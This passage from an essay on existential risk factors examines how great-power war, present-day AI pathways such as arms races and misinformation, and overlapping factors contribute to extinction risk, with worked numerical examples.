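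People disagree most about the largest risks. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 per cent. If great-power war accounted for a tenth of that, its contribution would be 0.1 percentage points, about a seventeenth of Ord's figure. Two people could therefore agree completely on how war affects other risks and still disagree widely about its contribution.

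### Great-power war

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a war between great powers by 2050 at about 1 in 3. It describes three ways conflict between them could affect the distant future. Rivalry could make other dangers worse, a war could itself cause an existential catastrophe, and its outcome could change which countries and values dominate afterwards.

Rivalry can do damage without a war. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but the number of nuclear warheads in the world grew from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union also kept developing biological weapons for decades after it signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. In 2022, China withdrew from climate talks with the United States over Taiwan, and Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

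The third route could make humanity's long-run course better or worse. Most of the world was autocratic before the Second World War, and the Allied victory led to a wave of democratisation and to new international institutions. If an authoritarian alliance with modern surveillance won a war, it might instead entrench its power worldwide. 80,000 Hours therefore treats the effect of a war on the long-run course as ambiguous, and gives more weight to the destruction and to dangerous new weapons.

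To calculate how much any of these routes adds to existential risk, a researcher has to estimate each step both with and without a war. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that someone invents a new weapon of mass destruction this century, and a 2 per cent chance that its use would cause an existential catastrophe. Suppose also that governments would have a 10 per cent chance of using it in peacetime and a 50 per cent chance in a great-power war. The existential risk from the weapon is then 0.12 per cent without a war and 0.6 per cent with one. If a war has a 40 per cent chance of happening, the overall risk is about 0.31 per cent, and the possibility of war accounts for 0.19 percentage points of it.

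80,000 Hours estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 per cent. For the low end, it starts with its estimate of the existential risk from nuclear weapons, 0.01 per cent. It attributes about half of that, 0.005 per cent, to escalation in a major conflict, and assumes similar amounts for biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war, for a total of 0.025 per cent.

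For the high end, 80,000 Hours used a statistical model that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to data on wars since 1816. The median war in the data killed 8,000 people in battle, but the average is 334,000 because the Second World War alone killed almost 17 million. Braumoeller's model implies that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing extinction, so 50 wars in a century would give a 1.5 per cent chance. 80,000 Hours thought this too high, because a war that killed everyone would have to be more than 100 times as large as the Second World War, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop long before then. It settled on 1 per cent, then doubled both its low and high figures to include wars that leave survivors but do lasting damage.

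Ord's figure of 1.7 points falls inside this range, but the two estimates agree less closely than that suggests. Ord included every way that war and the threat of war raise existential risk, while the 80,000 Hours range leaves out indirect effects, such as a breakdown in cooperation that leads someone to release a dangerous AI system. The highest value in the range is also 40 times the lowest. One of the inputs to the range, the estimate for nuclear weapons, is a tenth of Ord's, although Ord was an adviser to 80,000 Hours.

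Russia's invasion of Ukraine could be a risk factor if it made a war between great powers more likely, even though it was not one itself. Ord had written in his book that a great-power war in the 2020s seemed "almost unthinkable". About four years later, in his talk *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the invasion had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war. He also expected arsenals to grow. The only remaining treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to lapse, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding that work.

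A rough calculation suggests how much a shock like this might matter. One 80,000 Hours estimate puts the chance of a major great-power war by 2100 at 45 per cent. If Ord's 1.7 points come entirely from wars that actually happen, each such war would add nearly 4 points to existential risk. A smaller war that raised the chance of a great-power war by 5 percentage points would then add almost 0.2 points, about as much as the shock in the earlier invented example. Any of these inputs could be badly wrong. But historians and forecasters can investigate how much the invasion changed the chance of a larger war more easily than how much it changed the chance of extinction.

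### Present and near-term AI

The framing can also apply to gradual change. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) traced seven pathways by which AI systems that already existed, or that developers were clearly on the way to building, could add to existential risk even if nobody ever built a machine with human-level general intelligence.

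| Pathway | What could happen | Risks it could raise |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | States compete over AI and neglect safety | Loss of control over advanced AI; less attention to all other risks |
| Great-power war | Rivalry over AI leads to fighting | Nuclear and biological weapons |
| Malicious use | Someone designs a pathogen or spreads disinformation with AI | Pandemics; a divided and misinformed public |
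| Carbon emissions | Companies train large models with a great deal of energy | Climate change |
| Surveillance | Governments watch their citizens more closely | A repressive regime that lasts indefinitely |
| Lobbying | Technology companies gain power over the governments that regulate them | Worse political decisions about any risk |
| Information | Social media algorithms spread falsehoods and anger | Pandemics; climate change; worse political decisions |

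Some of these pathways have several steps. On the information pathway, social media companies design algorithms to keep people's attention, which favour content that makes users angry. People see mostly what they already agree with, become more polarised, and elect politicians who are less willing to compromise. Legislatures then find it harder to pass laws against any serious danger. The same process can also weaken the response to a particular hazard. During COVID-19, for example, false claims about vaccines spread widely online, and controlling a worse pandemic would depend even more on public cooperation.

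Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen illustrate the lobbying pathway with a February 2021 dispute over an Australian plan to make online platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the two sides reached an agreement. The case shows that a company can put pressure on a government, but not that such pressure would worsen the response to an existential risk.

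The emissions pathway is also weak as it stands. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model produced 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. That is less than a hundred-millionth of what the world emits in a year, so the pathway depends on how many models people train and how large those models become. Surveillance, by contrast, might cause an existential catastrophe without another hazard. If it allowed a repressive regime to last for ever, that would meet both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of an existential catastrophe.

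Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively concluded that relations between states deserved the most study, because tensions there acted on five of the six sources of risk they had identified. Surveillance seemed less worrying because it affected only one. They called such comparisons "speculative at best", and a pathway that affects one large risk can matter more than one that affects several small ones. By Ord's estimates, eliminating all the existential risk from nuclear war would reduce total risk by 0.1 percentage points, while cutting the risk from AI by a tenth would reduce it by a whole point.

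They also chose not to weigh the benefits of AI, such as better tools for responding to disasters. AI's contribution to existential risk, in Ord's sense, is a net effect, since removing AI would remove its benefits too. The paper therefore identifies ways AI could raise existential risk but does not establish that AI raises it overall. Measuring even one of these ways takes a separate study. The survey of biosecurity experts discussed earlier did this for malicious use, but its question was about an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, so someone would still have to estimate how often such an epidemic would lead to an existential catastrophe.

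### Counting the same risk twice

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are hostile to each other, and one has a warning system prone to false alarms. Existential risk is 5 per cent while both problems are present. If the states made peace, a false alarm would not lead to war, and if engineers fixed the system, there would be no false alarm. Either change would lower the risk to 1 per cent.

| Invented figures | Faulty warning system | Reliable warning system |
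|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | 5% | 1% |
| Friendly states | 1% | 1% |

The total risk is 5 per cent. Making peace would reduce it by 4 percentage points, and so would fixing the system, so hostility and the system's fault each contribute 4 points. These contributions add up to 8 points, which is more than the total risk, and doing both would reduce the risk by only 4 points.

Both contributions are correct, but adding them together is a mistake. Each describes what would happen if people removed one factor and left everything else alone, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that contributions need not add up because factors overlap. Epidemiologists face the same problem when, for example, a man would not have developed lung cancer without both smoking and exposure to asbestos, so his death counts fully against each. Someone who added up ten overlapping factors at 4 points each could conclude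 that they caused 40 points of risk, when removing all ten might reduce the risk by only 4. Adding the 1.7 points for great-power war to Ord's total of 1 in 6 would also be a mistake, because the total already includes them.

In the example, solving either problem would save the 4 points, so a government could solve just the cheaper one. It should then recalculate, because the other problem's contribution would have fallen to zero. To divide the credit between the two, one could average over the two possible orders of solving them. The first problem solved would save 4 points and the second would save none, so each problem would average 2, and the averages would add up to the 4 points saved.

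Researchers can also underestimate how much these factors contribute. Suppose that either problem alone were enough to keep the risk at 5 per cent, and that it fell to 1 per cent only if both disappeared. Removing only the hostility or fixing only the system would leave the risk unchanged. A researcher who tested the factors one at a time would therefore give each a contribution of zero and might recommend ignoring them, although solving both would reduce the risk by 4 percentage points.

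This second case is closer to the view of Kasirzadeh and other critics, who think that many separate weaknesses can each help to keep society fragile. To detect such effects, researchers have to estimate the risk for combinations of factors. Two factors have four combinations, as in the table, but ten have 1,024, which is too many to judge each one carefully. Researchers would therefore have to choose a few that they had some reason to think important.

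### Whether the framing joins the two sides

The idea of risk factors brings the two sides closer. Ord cares about existential risk above all, and he accepted that wars that humanity would survive may add more of it than all asteroids and volcanoes combined. Defenders of the field who agree with him cannot call lesser shocks irrelevant. Critics can argue that the field left out something important by its own standards, without persuading anyone to drop Bostrom's definition. Defenders can still leave the prevention of wars and financial crises to others, but estimating how much those shocks add to existential risk becomes part of the field's work.

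The estimates rest on judgement, however, and the difference between two of them is even less reliable. A researcher who puts total existential risk somewhere between 5 and 30 per cent cannot detect a difference of 0.1 points by comparing two such totals. Ord avoided part of this problem by asking what proportion of the total a factor accounts for, so he could say "a tenth" without first settling whether the total was 5 or 30 per cent. The proportion is still a guess, but other people can examine the reasons for it. *Democratising Risk* likewise asks researchers in the field to be open about the moral and empirical assumptions in their analyses. Some steps in the reasoning can also be tested. Forecasters can predict whether a war will lead to new weapons programmes or the collapse of a treaty, and find out within a few years whether they were right, although nobody can check how much the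 war changed the chance of extinction.

Ord worried that almost anything could count as a factor, and called his idea "a dangerous observation". Better education, for example, might be what he called a security factor, something that lowers existential risk. People who already wanted to work on education could then tell themselves that they were preventing extinction, and abandon neglected problems where they might achieve more. But he also thought the field was too insular without the idea.

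He answered by asking how much difference a person could make, as well as how large the factor is. The sixth chapter of *The Precipice* ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. *A critique of The Precipice* describes this framework as a way to estimate the effect of adding resources to a problem. 80,000 Hours guesses that reducing the chance of great-power conflict by a given amount is at least ten times as hard as reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. The next table applies that ratio to Ord's figures, assuming that a certain effort would remove 1 per cent of the risk from engineered pandemics or from natural hazards.

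| | Contribution (percentage points) | Share removed by the same effort | Reduction in existential risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3 | 1% | 0.033 |
| Great-power war | 1.7 | 0.1% | 0.0017 |
| All natural hazards | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001 |

On these numbers, work on engineered pandemics is about 20 times as effective as work on war, which is about 17 times as effective as work on natural hazards. Great-power war therefore deserves more attention than asteroids, but it isn't the best place to start, despite its large contribution to existential risk. The same method lets researchers set aside factors whose effects are real but tiny. However, it requires an estimate for each factor, and nobody seems to have made one for financial crises or populism.

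A shock can also lower later risk by frightening people into taking precautions. Ord's formula allows for this, because a shock that reduced risk on balance would have a negative contribution. It is harder to determine whether a particular shock raised or lowered risk. Ord called COVID-19 a warning shot that made worldwide catastrophes much easier to imagine. Scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two years, and researchers learned how much cleaner indoor air could limit infections. These advances should help against engineered pathogens as well as natural ones.

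But the pandemic prompted fewer precautions than people in biosecurity had expected. Ord found that, from the start, spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States, whereas they had assumed that governments would spend heavily for a while before losing interest. He also concluded that the common threat, which he had hoped would unite people, did so for only a few months before they divided along national and political lines. COVID-19 therefore seems to have improved the technology more than the politics. It might still have reduced existential risk, but no one has published a convincing estimate either way.

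It can be just as unclear whether a measure meant to remove a factor would raise or lower existential risk. Ord's imaginary button abolishes great-power war with no side effects, but real policies have them. Some scholars think that large nuclear arsenals make such wars less likely, but the arsenals could also make a war far more destructive. 80,000 Hours considers the overall effect of nuclear deterrence on existential risk ambiguous. Removing a factor could therefore reduce risk by at most the factor's contribution, assuming the method has no other effects, so the value of a particular policy has to be estimated separately.

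The framing is weakest against the objection that it ignores harm to people alive now. If one disaster kills 20 million people and another kills nobody, but each adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction, the two are equal as risk factors. Someone who counts only present lives would judge the first disaster mainly by its 20 million deaths, since the added risk of extinction amounts to only 800,000 expected deaths (0.01 per cent of 8 billion people). Someone who also counts future lives, as in the earlier example, would consider the 20 million deaths a small part of the total.

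Defenders can answer that Ord's formula measures only existential risk, and that a government can count present deaths separately and give them whatever weight its citizens choose. This answer is reasonable for a government but less satisfying to critics such as Schuster and Woods, who object not only to the field's estimates but also to its attitude towards past and present suffering. A researcher could include every pandemic and war as a risk factor and still regard the victims mainly as a source of danger to later generations. The framing gives the two sides a common way to argue about the consequences of lesser shocks, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement about values.

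### The same shock by hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The formula that Liu, Lauta and Maas adapted from disaster research, hazard × vulnerability × exposure, leads to different advice from Ord's about the same shock. A researcher who used only Ord's formula would compare a world with a great-power war to a world without one, and learn what preventing the war would be worth. Liu and colleagues would ask what the war might weaken, and what else people could do about those weaknesses. Their approach suggests more policies, such as ending launch-on-warning or growing a greater variety of crops.

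In the earlier invented example, a war that weakened the systems people rely on doubled the existential risk from a hazard, such as an engineered pathogen, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. If such a war has a 40 per cent chance of happening, the overall risk from the hazard is 0.14 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if war were ruled out.

| Measure | Remaining existential risk | Reduction (percentage points) |
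|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14% | None |
| Abolish the war | 0.10% | 0.04 |
| Halve exposure | 0.07% | 0.07 |
| Do both | 0.05% | 0.09 |

Halving exposure, perhaps by separating critical systems so that a failure in one could not spread, would reduce the risk more than abolishing the war. It would probably also be easier, and it would still help if the pathogen appeared in peacetime. A researcher who calculated only the war's contribution would miss this. The reductions overlap again, so doing both lowers the risk by 0.09 points rather than 0.11.

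The two formulas are compatible because exposure and vulnerability can themselves be risk factors, and a researcher can estimate total risk with and without each of them. Ord's formula measures the size of a risk factor but gives little help in deciding which factors to measure. Researchers can look for candidates using Liu and colleagues' categories, which identify weaknesses but don't rank them by size. For a financial crisis, a researcher could use the categories to list what a long depression might damage, such as budgets for disease surveillance, trust in government, or cooperation between rival powers. The researcher could then ask forecasters how much each kind of damage would raise the chance of a global catastrophe, and drop the ones that made no appreciable difference.
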